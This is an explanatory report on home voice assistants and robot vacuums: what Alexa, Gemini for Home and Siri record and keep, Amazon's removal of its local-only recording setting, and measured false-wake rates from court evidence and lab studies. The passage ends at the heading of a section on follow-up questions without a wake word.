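# Voice assistants and robots in the home: what they record, who uses it, and how they affect the people who live with them

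## What are home voice assistants and home robots, and how common are they?

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers them or acts on them. The best-known examples are Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri. At home, people mostly use one through a smart speaker, which is an internet-connected speaker with microphones and sometimes a screen or a camera. The most common home robot is the robot vacuum, a low disc on wheels that cleans the floor by itself. Many models now use a camera to navigate. Both kinds of product bring sensors and an internet connection into the home.

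### One request and one cleaning run

An Alexa speaker runs a small program that continuously compares the sounds in the room with a single pattern, the wake word, which is the word or phrase that makes the device start sending sound to the company. When someone says, "Alexa, turn off the light," the program detects the wake word and the speaker streams what follows to Amazon. Servers there work out which lamp the person means, send the command and return a short spoken reply. Handling requests on the company's servers instead of on the device is called cloud processing.

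Wake-word matching is approximate, so television dialogue that sounds enough like "Alexa" can activate the speaker. An activation when nobody said the wake word is called a false wake, or a "false accept" in Google's terminology.

Now suppose the same household starts its vacuum from a phone. The robot leaves its dock, finds its position on a floor plan it made on earlier runs, and covers the rooms in parallel rows. It detects a shoe with its camera or laser and steers around it. When it returns to the dock, it uploads a record of the run, and the phone shows a map with the cleaned area shaded. The map is a fairly accurate floor plan of the home, often with the rooms named.

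The person who set up each machine, the registrant, connected it to an account and accepted the company's terms. Anyone else the device may record, such as a partner, a child, a guest or a cleaner, is a non-registrant. The distinction matters because companies sell these products for everyone in the house to use. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) is a Japanese account of the Tokyo event where Amazon launched its newest assistant. Gianmaria Visconti, who manages Alexa in the Asia-Pacific region, contrasted it with AI on personal phones and described children getting homework help and older people getting medicine reminders, all by voice. In a staged demonstration, an Amazon manager said that two people were coming to dinner and asked for ideas. The assistant recommended ginger pork because one guest liked home cooking and the other loved meat. In a real home, this would mean that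 the assistant held facts about two people who had never seen the terms.

Visconti also told the audience that users don't have to repeat the wake word at every turn of a conversation. This is more natural, but it makes the wake word a less reliable sign of when the device is sending sound.

### From the Roomba to assistants with language models

Robot vacuums came first. iRobot, an American company, began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. The early models kept no map and simply changed direction when they bumped into something. In 2015 the Roomba 980 added Wi-Fi and a camera, which helped it locate itself and clean in straight lines. The Roomba j7, released in 2021, had a forward-facing camera at about ankle height to recognise cables and pet mess. By then Chinese makers such as Roborock and Ecovacs were competing hard with iRobot. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and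 agreed to be taken over by Picea, the Chinese company that built its robots.

Voice assistants reached the public on phones, with Apple's Siri in 2011. They came to home speakers in late 2014, when Amazon offered the first Echo to invited American customers for $199. Google Home followed in 2016 at $129 and Apple's HomePod in 2018 at $349. Smaller, cheaper speakers did more to spread the technology. Amazon was selling the Echo Dot for $49.99 by the end of 2016, and Apple introduced the 3.3-inch-tall HomePod mini for $99 in October 2020 (Apple, 2020).

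The assistants on those speakers recognised a limited set of commands, such as setting a timer, reporting the weather, playing a song or controlling a lamp. An LLM-based assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, so it can hold an open conversation and understand loosely phrased requests. One Japanese tester of Amazon's version liked being able to ask it to turn down the air conditioner and turn on the fan in a single request. All three big companies have begun to replace their older assistants with LLM-based ones, at different speeds.

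Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and began early access in the United States the following month. Canada got a limited release that autumn, and Alexa+ opened to everyone there in June 2026 (Quintet, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*, 2026). Early access began in India in September (GadgetBond, *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India*, 2026) and in Japan on 29 October. Alexa+ is free in Japan during early access. It will then cost ¥3,000 a month, with no extra charge for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and entertainment subscription (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026).

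Google opened Gemini for Home to early users in the United States in October 2025, and its Google Home Speaker went on sale on 25 June 2026. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google's new Gemini-powered smart speaker is finally available for pre-order* that the purchase includes a six-month trial of Google Home Premium, a subscription that unlocks Gemini Live, Google's mode for free-flowing conversation. The speaker costs €119.99 in the euro area, according to Telecompaper's *Google Home Speaker launches 24 June for USD 100*, and ¥16,800 in Japan, according to ケータイ Watch's *Gemini搭載「Google Home スピーカー」発表、6月25日発売で1万6800円* (2026). In July, Morgan (2026) reported in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* that Google was extending Gemini Live to first-generation Google Home speakers and displays. A household can therefore have an LLM-based assistant on a speaker it bought years earlier.

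Apple was the last to rebuild its assistant, announcing Siri AI in June 2026 (Apple, 2026). The new Siri can draw on a user's messages, emails and photos, and runs partly on the user's device and partly on Apple's servers. Apple developed it in collaboration with Google's Gemini, according to Hall (2026) in *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features*. Apple released it to the public on 14 September with iOS 27, the iPhone's software (AppleInsider, 2026, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*). It worked in English first, and other languages followed on 26 October. Apple said in June that the assistant would not initially be available on iPhones, iPads or watches in the European Union, or on any device in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements there.

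Apple's home speakers lag behind its phones. The HomePod mini 2 went on sale on 30 October without Siri AI, which Apple promises in a later update (MacRumors, *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away*, 2026). The update will reach only some markets (Viticci, *Apple Reveals HomePod mini 2 with New Colors, Richer Sound*, 2026). Apple also launched the HomeView, a smart display with a seven-inch square screen (Miller, *Apple unveils new HomeView smart display*, 2026). It can show personalised content for up to six people, and the latest Apple TV box has microphones for Siri (MacRumors, *Welcome Home*, 2026).

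Amazon updated its own range on 28 October with products including an Echo Studio speaker with a camera (Amazon, 2026). A user can hold up a board game and ask for the rules, show it a cereal box to reorder the cereal, or look into the room from a phone while away. The new bedside clock, the Echo Time, has no camera, but the Japanese launch material describes an ultrasonic sleep monitor inside it.

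| Device | On sale from | US price | Assistant at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker | 25 June 2026 | $99.99 | Gemini for Home | Kerns |
| Echo Dot | 28 October 2026 | $99.99 | Alexa+ | Amazon |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | 28 October 2026 | $249.99 | Alexa+ | Amazon |
| HomePod mini 2 | 30 October 2026 | $149 | Older Siri | Viticci |
| HomeView | 13 November 2026 | $299 | Siri AI | Miller |

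### How many homes have them

Independent surveys are the best guide to ownership because they measure how many people have a device at home, which sales figures do not. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that a quarter of adults had a smart speaker. NPR and Edison Research put the share at 35% in 2022. These figures are now dated, but they suggest that roughly a third of American adults lived with a smart speaker before LLM-based assistants arrived. They don't show whether the new software has since brought smart speakers into more homes or only given existing owners more uses for them.

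Companies report much higher numbers, but they count devices or customers rather than homes. Amazon reported 600 million Alexa devices worldwide in February 2025, but one home may have a speaker in every room, and some devices may be unused. In October 2026 Amazon wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using the new Alexa experiences and were talking to Alexa two to three times more. That count can include people without a speaker, since Prime members can also reach Alexa+ through tablets, an app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). The increase in talking is also hard to interpret, because early users of a new assistant are likely to be people who already used the old one a lot.

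There is less evidence on how many homes own robot vacuums, and most of it counts machines rather than homes. iRobot said it had sold more than 50 million robots worldwide since 2002, a total that includes both worn-out Roombas and their replacements. The market research firm IDC counted about 20 million robot vacuums shipped worldwide in 2024, with Roborock ahead of iRobot. Those are large numbers for an appliance that costs from a couple of hundred dollars to well over a thousand, but we cannot tell from them what share of homes have a robot vacuum or how many of the vacuums have cameras.

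The most concrete recent numbers on how heavily people use the speakers come from Japan, where Alexa arrived in 2017. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* quotes Mai Maruyama, who runs Amazon's Echo business there, as saying that customers had exchanged words with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. She also said that in the past year Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions, such as switching on an air conditioner, and Echo devices had played more than 520 million hours of music.

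Thirty billion exchanges in three years is about 27 million a day. Amazon says only that it has "millions" of customers in Japan. If it has five million, that would be five or six requests each a day, and if it has ten million, fewer than three. At the same event, Amazon put the number of connected smart-home devices in Japan at more than 15 million, or roughly one command per device every two days. So typical use is a handful of short, routine requests, like Maruyama's examples of morning alarms, the weather, music and a call to grandparents. The figures are Amazon's, and nobody outside the company has audited them. They are also averages, which could combine a few homes that talk to Alexa all day with many that have nearly stopped.

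### What the companies hope to earn

For years Amazon treated the speaker as a way to sell other things. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, said in 2012 that the company sold its Kindle reading device at about cost and made its money when people used it. Amazon struggled to make money from people using Alexa, partly because they often used it for tasks that earned nothing, such as setting timers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

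LLM-based assistants give the companies another chance to make money, partly through shopping. In the Tokyo demonstration, the manager asked what to take on a mountain hike, had the assistant add a rain jacket to her basket, and then booked a restaurant table for four. Amazon plans links with Japanese services for restaurant bookings, food delivery and tickets. In the summer it also introduced Amazon Wallet, which lets people pay for bookings by voice (Mehrotra, 2026, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*). The companies could also make money from advertising based on what people say or do with the device.

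Companies also make money from subscriptions. Amazon announced Alexa+ at $19.99 a month in the US for people without Prime, when Prime itself cost $14.99. Almost nobody has a good reason to pay the higher price, so it seems designed to sell Prime memberships and keep existing members. Google charges more directly. Most of the advanced Gemini features on its new speaker require a Google Home Premium subscription (Davies, 2026, *The new Google Home Speaker will finally replace the Next Audio*), and early buyers' six-month trials will end around the turn of the year. Apple has less need to do either, because its speaker is most useful to people who already own its other products. Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 will use personal context from a paired Apple device, and people without a suitable iPhone or iPad will get only general knowledge and conversation.

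The hardware is also getting more expensive. Apple raised the price of the HomePod mini from $99 to $129 in June 2026 and charges $149 for the new model, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini*. The new Echo Dot costs twice what Amazon charged for a Dot in 2016. Robot vacuum makers never relied on selling cheap hardware to the same degree, since their buyers pay for most of the machine up front.

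## What does a voice assistant record, and where does it go?

When someone asks Alexa to turn off a light, Amazon's servers can store a sound recording, a written transcript and a log entry for what the assistant did. Amazon keeps these under different rules, so deleting the recording may not delete the other two. Google and Apple process requests in much the same order, but Amazon has explained its system in more detail, partly because customers have taken it to court.

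### From the microphone to the activity log

An Echo's microphones run whenever it has power, unless someone has pressed the button that disconnects them. The speaker keeps the latest moments of sound in a buffer, a small amount of memory that new sound constantly overwrites, because its detector can match the word "Alexa" only after someone has finished saying it. By default, the sound stays on the device until the detector finds a match, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

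According to *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, each device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second. At that rate, even a very accurate detector will sometimes wake by mistake.

When the detector finds a match, a light on the speaker turns blue and streaming begins. The stream starts with a fraction of a second of buffered sound from before the wake word. (In 2014 Amazon described this as "a few seconds" in its FAQs.) Amazon's servers then run a more powerful detector on the same audio and end the stream if it finds no wake word. This can cut short a stream started by mistake, but only after some audio has left the house.

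If the wake word passes the check, the servers turn the speech into text. In Alexa+, a language model interprets that text using other information, such as which lamps the home has and what the person asked a moment ago, and picks an action. Some requests go to a skill, an add-on program for Alexa often made by another company. The skill's developer can receive the text of the request but not the recording.

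Amazon then saves the recording and transcript in the registrant's account, where the registrant can play and read them. Both stay there until someone deletes them, unless the registrant chooses a time limit of 3 or 18 months, counted from the last request in the same conversation. Amazon also uses the recordings and transcripts to train its software, and employees or contractors review a very small sample.

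The activity log is harder to clear. After someone deletes a conversation, Amazon may still keep records of what Alexa did, including the reminders it set, the products it searched for and the orders it placed. The log can also include things nobody said. If a person turns a connected thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new temperature so that it can answer later questions about the heating. The registrant can delete this smart-home history or have it expire automatically, but if it expires, Amazon may keep a summary, for instance that a certain light is often on in the evening.

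Deletion has other limits. Amazon says it can take some time, and that the data may still affect Alexa's answers until then. Systems that Amazon has already trained on the data stay in use. A newer page, Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, adds that when someone reports a problem, for example by tapping the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of that transcript to improve the service. In the Washington case, the judge assumed, without deciding, that Amazon had failed to carry out some requests to delete audio and had kept transcripts after deleting the audio. Amazon's current controls cover recordings and transcripts together.

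### How a voiceprint works

A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that software uses to recognise who is speaking. Amazon calls its version a voice ID. A user can create one by reciting phrases that Alexa supplies or by letting Alexa learn their voice during a conversation.

Amazon describes the result only as an "acoustic model" of the voice, which it stores in the cloud and updates over time. The standard method in speaker recognition uses a neural network that turns a clip of speech into a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many speakers, adjusting it until clips of the same person give similar lists and clips of different people give dissimilar ones, whatever the words. To enrol someone, the system averages the lists from several clips. Call that average *v*, and call the list from a new request *u*. The system can then score the match by the angle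 between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The assistant treats the speaker as the household member with the highest score, if that score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the assistant fail more often to recognise a resident with a cold, while lowering it makes the assistant mistake visitors for residents more often.

Alexa matches a speaker to a voice ID so that it can call them by name and personalise its answers. A skill (an Alexa app) may also get a number that lets it tell one household member from another. Amazon deletes a voice ID that it has not recognised for 18 months. Voiceprints have also drawn lawsuits, because people can't change their voice the way they can change a password.

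Google's version, Voice Match, also affects how long Google keeps a request. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google saves the requests of a person with Voice Match to that person's Google Account while a setting called Home History is on. Google says on its privacy page for home devices that it stores the transcripts of unidentified guests only temporarily and does not train its AI models on them. People who never give Google a voiceprint therefore get more privacy, but this depends on the matching. Google could save a guest's requests in the owner's history if the guest sounds enough like the owner. To recognize a guest, the system also has to compare the guest's voice with those of the residents.

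Apple does more of this on the user's own devices. Its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that these devices share a small sample of the user's requests to improve recognition on each device, with end-to-end encryption so that Apple cannot read the sample on the way.

### How Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Until 2025, some Echo owners could choose not to send Amazon recordings of their requests. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the speaker transcribe speech itself and send Amazon only the text. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Amazon emailed the people who had turned the setting on to tell them it would stop working on 28 March.

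Accounts differ on which models had the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) lists the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, for customers in the United States with devices set to English. The blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* quotes Amazon's help text, which lists the full-size fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. According to that text, the Dot was one of several third- to fifth-generation speakers that could use the setting if one of the more capable devices was on the same home network. Amazon's text is the better source, and the Dot's indirect access to the setting may explain the discrepancy.

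Even with the setting on, Amazon received some sound for calls, messages, announcements and creating a voice ID. A few features, such as live translation, didn't work at all.

Amazon's explanation was that new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It also said that hardly anyone used the setting. KIRO 7 reported the figure as fewer than 0.03% of Echo users. That is weak evidence of how many people wanted the setting, because it was off by default, worked on a limited set of devices in one country and language, and switched off other features. The blogger who quoted the help text owned an Echo Dot that supported the setting and had never heard of it.

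The AI argument also explains only part of the change. It makes sense for Alexa+, but Amazon removed the setting even for people who kept the original Alexa, whose speakers had been transcribing requests without trouble. Amazon's statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Malwarebytes, seems closer to the full reason. The company said it was focusing on the privacy tools that customers used most and that worked well with generative AI. Maintaining a separate process for a fraction of a percent of users costs money, and Alexa had been losing a lot of money.

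Amazon moved owners who ignored the email to "Don't save recordings" rather than to the ordinary default, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Under this setting, recordings still go to Amazon, which processes and then deletes them. The user has to trust that the deletion happens and that nothing goes wrong first. Under "don't send", recordings never reached Amazon's servers, so nobody could leak them, listen to them or demand them from Amazon.

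Amazon received the words people spoke under both settings. With "don't save", Amazon keeps transcripts until a conversation has been inactive for 30 days, according to its *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. The old setting protected the other information in the sound, such as the speaker's identity and mood, or someone talking in the background. With "don't save", Amazon also deletes every voice ID on the account, so a household that wants Alexa to tell its members apart must let Amazon store recordings.

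### What the three companies keep today

Google's and Apple's default audio settings are more private than Amazon's. The table gives the rules in the companies' own documents for an adult who keeps the default settings, followed by the strictest setting that still lets the assistant work.

| | Alexa | Gemini for Home | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Kept until the user deletes it | Not kept unless the user opts in | Not kept unless the user opts in |
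| Transcripts | Kept until the user deletes them | 18 months | Up to two years, longer for a reviewed sample |
| Stored under | Amazon account | Google Account | Random identifier |
| Strictest setting | No saved sound; transcripts go after 30 inactive days | Up to 24 hours | Same as the default |
| Source | Amazon | Google | Apple |

When a user turns Home History off, Google keeps their activity for up to 24 hours to run the service and process feedback. When it is on, Google also uses the activity to train generative AI models and keeps it for 18 months by default. The user can change that limit to 3 or 36 months, or remove it.

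Apple keeps transcripts longer than Google does by default but makes them harder to connect to anyone. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no link to the person's Apple Account. This protects people fairly well against someone searching for everything a particular person said, but less well when a request itself contains a name or an address. To interpret requests, the device may also send Apple the names of contacts, apps and the people who share the home. One drawback of the anonymity is that Apple's terms explain how to delete the transcripts on one's own device but give no way to pick out and delete the copies Apple holds.

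People who agree to help improve Siri share much more with Apple. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, allows the company to store audio of all their requests for up to two years, and to keep the small portion that reviewers have examined for longer. Only Apple employees may listen to the recordings. The choice someone makes when setting up an iPhone also applies to any new Apple device they set up with it, such as a speaker in the kitchen, though they can change it for each device afterwards.

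Apple's main Siri terms date from February 2026, seven months before it released Siri AI. Apple sends AI requests that are too large for the device to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. It says it doesn't link these requests to the user's account, and users can export a report of which requests left the device. Apple has published the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, which makes its promise easier to check than most privacy policies. Before the launch, EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* cited a Bloomberg report that users of the new Siri app would be able to keep their chats for 30 days, a year or indefinitely.

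### What LLM-based assistants add

An LLM-based assistant works better the longer it can listen and the more it knows about the household, which gives companies more reason to collect data.

Some voice assistants now keep the microphone open for longer. When someone joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without the wake word. The mode stays on after they leave Alexa+ until they turn it off. Amazon acknowledges that the mode can go wrong, for example when a person gets an answer from Alexa and then talks to someone else in the room. On some Echo devices with a screen, a person facing the camera can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word. Google's Gemini Live keeps the microphone on until a short silence, and Google asks owners to warn other people in the home about it.

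These assistants also remember things people tell them. If someone mentions liking Thai food, Alexa may store that and use it later to suggest a restaurant. People can also ask Alexa+ to keep notes, which anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to access. Amazon may keep these preferences and notes even after the user deletes the conversation they came from.

Voice assistants can also collect information from linked accounts. When a user connects an email account to Alexa+, Amazon stores content from the messages, such as contacts and upcoming events. Many of the people in those emails will never have used Alexa. Users can also send Alexa documents and pictures. If they later delete a file, Amazon may keep the text it extracted, a description of the images or a summary. Details from an emailed school letter could therefore remain in a child's calendar after the letter is deleted.

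A voice assistant with a camera can also record what the room looks like. Amazon's new Echo Studio with Home Camera has the same four microphones and processor as the 2025 Echo Studio and differs only in its camera, according to Kerns (2026) in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*. Amazon still sells the version without a camera "for those who prefer no camera", as quoted by Popa (2026) in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*. Buyers can therefore choose whether to have a camera, but visitors have to notice which model is in the room.

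Amazon's general rules for Echo cameras treat images differently from information derived from them. An indicator shows whenever images or video are being sent to the cloud. The device also analyses the camera's view locally and sends Amazon reports of certain events, such as a person being nearby or facing the screen. Live View, which lets users see into the room from a phone, is on by default on some models and needs a separate setting on others. Turning the camera off stops all of this.

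On compatible Echo devices, a user can also create a visual ID, which identifies them by face as a voiceprint does by voice. Amazon deletes the visual ID after 18 months without a match. Apple's HomeView also has face recognition, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026).

### Does the processing have to happen in the cloud?

Amazon's own products suggest that a voice assistant doesn't need to send recordings out of the home to carry out simple commands. Some Echo speakers can control lights, plugs and switches when the internet is down, through a feature called Local Voice Control. The speaker still uploads the recording of the request once the connection returns, after it has carried out the command. Apple (2025) says it does as much as possible on the device and uses its servers for features that need them.

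Loosely worded requests are harder for a small model to handle. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), Huang, Shen and two colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University gave two models the same vague command and the same list of household devices. One was Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, which ran on a server in the home. The other was GPT-4, a much larger cloud model. GPT-4 drew on a wide range of relevant devices, while Llama 3 mentioned only the lights and the music player.

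The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the small model. Examples written by smart-home users improved its choice of devices by less than 10%. So they had GPT-4 write a large, varied set of commands and label each with the devices it should involve. Training on these helped much more, but the small model still trailed GPT-4.

Their finished system, HomeLLaMA, therefore handles requests at home first. If the user dislikes the answer and agrees to ask a cloud model for help, HomeLLaMA disguises the command before sending it. The household's preferences and device list stay on the local server. The researchers rate its plans as medium in quality, compared with high for two systems that run entirely on GPT-4 and low for two other local systems. They ran user studies with 100 people and concluded that performance was acceptable and privacy much better.

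I put moderate weight on this. The early tests used GPT-4's answers as the reference, so a small model could lose points for a sensible plan that wasn't among them. Llama 3 is also a 2024 model, and small models have improved a lot since then, so the remaining gap is probably narrower now. But HomeLLaMA needs a server in the house, with much more computing power than a $99 speaker, and the tests cover control of the home rather than general conversation or shopping.

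A household that wants local processing can already get it. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation project, has sold a $59 voice device since late 2024 that can use speech recognition running on a computer in the home. It suits people who are happy to run their own server, though most Echo owners presumably don't want to do that.

A middle option is to transcribe speech at home and send only the text to a large model in the cloud. Amazon's old setting did roughly this on hardware from 2020 and 2021. This approach would lose some features Amazon wants in Alexa+, such as responding to a person's tone of voice, and transcription on the device may be less accurate than on a server. But a language model can work from text, so introducing Alexa+ did not by itself require Amazon to collect audio.

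## How often do voice assistants record by mistake?

An Amazon Echo wakes by mistake one to three times a month on average, according to evidence in the Washington lawsuit over Alexa recordings. The rate varies a lot between homes, and researchers got far more false wakes when they played television dialogue to smart speakers. Most accidental recordings last only a few seconds. Researchers who measured the speakers' internet traffic found no sign that the major brands record all the time.

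### Why the detector makes mistakes

The program that detects the wake word has to be small enough to run constantly on a cheap device. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Echo and found that its model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The model gave each stretch of sound a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the Echo woke and started sending audio to Amazon. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the software classed the sound as a near miss and sent nothing. The threshold for waking dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, presumably because a wake word is harder to detect over other sound.

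Wherever Amazon sets the threshold, some people's "Alexa" will score below it and some other sounds will score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false wakes but makes more people repeat themselves. A better model can reduce both errors. Since April 2020, Google has let owners adjust this tradeoff with a sensitivity setting.

*Not All Speech Is Intent*, by the Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), tests a check that runs after a voice assistant activates and cancels the request if the activation seems unintended. The test used 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant, which human annotators had labelled as intended or unintended. When the software had to be 85% confident before cancelling, it stopped 55% of the unintended activations, but it also cancelled 21% of genuine requests that had background noise or some other problem. Requiring 90% confidence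 reduced these figures to 25% and 11%.

The next version added a memory of past mistakes, learned from reactions such as a user saying "stop". At 90% confidence, it stopped 41% of unintended activations and cancelled under 7% of genuine requests. This was a clear improvement, though most unintended activations were still not stopped. The check runs after the assistant has transcribed the speech, so it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the recording. More than a third of the activations in the sample were unintended, so we can't use it to estimate how often they happen in ordinary homes.

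### One error in a million

The March 2026 order in *Garner v. Amazon* by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington puts the error rate at about one false wake per million decisions. Applied to the 2.4 million decisions that each device makes in a month, that gives:

2,400,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 2.4 false wakes per device per month

This fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three. If the mistakes happen independently, at an average of 2.4 a month, the chance of a month without any is e^(−2.4), or about 9%. According to the order, Amazon declined to describe false wakes publicly as "very rare" because most people will eventually have one.

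An error rate this low still matters because the device makes far more decisions than it receives genuine requests. According to the order, about one recording in 100 is a false wake. If 2.4 false wakes a month make up 1% of recordings, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day. That is about 10,000 decisions for every recording. A detector that made one error per thousand decisions would wake by mistake 2,400 times a month, about ten times for every genuine request.

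These figures are approximate. At this stage of a case, a judge has to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, and it's unclear from the order whether the rate includes false wakes that Amazon's servers cut short. But eight recordings a day is plausible, and close to the handful of daily requests suggested by Amazon's figures for Japan.

Homes also differ widely from the average. The judge pointed out that a household could have false wakes every day if someone there is called Alexa or drives a Lexus. A home with three Echos should expect about seven a month. It is harder to say how many of them record a particular person. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge refused to let people who hadn't registered a device sue as a class under state wiretap laws, because they had no method for counting the unauthorised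 recordings of each person.

Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If 100 million were in use and each woke by mistake 2.4 times a month, there would be 240 million false wakes a month. At the same rate, the 600 million devices that Amazon reported in 2025 would have 1.4 billion.

The order, however, refers to evidence of only "hundreds of millions" of false wakes since Alexa was introduced. That is hard to reconcile with one to three per device per month, since 100 million active devices would reach such a total within months. Perhaps far fewer devices were in use than Amazon had sold, or the total covered only some countries or years. The rate per device is therefore more useful than any total for all devices.

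### What happened when researchers played television to the speakers

The two main independent experiments date from 2019 and 2020, before LLM-based assistants. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) put speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Harman Kardon in a soundproofed cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows, with more than a million words of dialogue. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and the researchers checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

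The study's best-known result, 0.95 false wakes an hour, is its worst case, from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during one show, *Riverdale*. Over all 12 shows in the American tests, that speaker had 53 distinct false wakes, or about 0.4 an hour. The headline of Abril (2020), *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day*, came from earlier results that Dubois and colleagues replaced in July 2020 after improving their analysis. Even at 0.95 an hour, a household would need to play television for 21 hours to get 20 false wakes.

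On every speaker, at least half of the false wakes lasted about four seconds or less. On Apple's HomePod, one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences of a private conversation.

The experiment also showed that speakers can fail to respond to their wake word. Characters said "Computer" 60 times, but a speaker with that wake word woke only 12 times. Dubois and colleagues suspected that Amazon had designed its software to ignore the word when it was out of context.

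Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers with a wider range of sound, including television, news broadcasts, audiobooks and recordings of dinner parties. They played each 24-hour sample twice, replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm it, and had two people check that nobody had said the wake word or a related word. The table compares their counts for English material with the highest hourly rate Dubois and colleagues found for any single show. The Amazon figures in both columns are for third-generation Echo Dots.

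| Wake word | False wakes in 312 hours of mixed audio (Schönherr and colleagues) | Highest hourly rate on one show (Dubois and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 100 | 0.18 |
| Computer | 80 | 0.58 |
| Amazon | 67 | 0.38 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.56 |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 0.60 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.58 |
| Cortana | 198 | 0.93 |

Microsoft's Cortana did worst in both experiments, but the other rankings differed. "Alexa" did best in one and second worst in the other, while "Hey Siri" did very well in one and poorly in the other. The experiments used different shows and software versions, and Schönherr and colleagues excluded any trigger they couldn't reproduce, which may have favoured Apple, whose false wakes were less repeatable. I would not choose a speaker based on either ranking.

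Many of the triggers sounded like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke the speaker set to respond to "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, could wake a speaker set to respond to "Amazon". The researchers found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices.

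They also showed that it is possible to predict such triggers. They had ten synthetic voices speak 50,000 English words and then looked for a formula that would rank the words that woke a speaker as closest to its wake word. The formula counts how many sounds someone would have to change to turn one word into the other:

distance = (*s*·*S* + *d*·*D* + *i*·*I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of sounds substituted, deleted and inserted, *N* is the total number of sounds, and *s*, *d* and *i* are weights. The best weights were 1.46 for substitutions, 1.30 for deletions and 0.24 for insertions, so extra sounds do much less than missing or changed sounds to stop a phrase from passing as the wake word. With further adjustments for particular sounds, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the speaker. Applying the method to phrases from the dinner-party transcripts also showed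 that "fresh parmesan" could wake a speaker listening for "Amazon".

### Why laboratory rates are higher than company rates

Schönherr and colleagues played 120 hours of television, as much as someone watches in a month at four hours a day. The "Alexa" speaker had 31 false wakes, a rate about 13 times that in the court order.

Several things explain part of the gap. Many Echos are in bedrooms or kitchens where nobody speaks for most of the day, whereas the smart speakers in the experiment were a metre from a loudspeaker playing constant dialogue. About half of the accidental triggers failed the second check on the companies' servers, so leaving those out would roughly halve the count. The researchers also counted any passage that woke the speaker in either of two runs, though it might not do so every time.

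Newer devices may make fewer mistakes too. For all four of Amazon's wake words, Dubois and colleagues measured a lower highest hourly rate of mistaken activations on the third-generation Echo Dot than on the second. Some sounds that woke the Echo Dots in November 2019 seldom did so in February 2020. The researchers thought Amazon might be adapting the detector to what it picked up, but they couldn't confirm this.

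Amazon's count may also be too low, because the company may not know about a false wake if its servers also mistake the sound for the wake word and nobody reports it. The court's figure is still the better guide to an average device, but a household with a speaker next to a television that is often on could plausibly have several false wakes a week.

### Follow-up questions without a wake word

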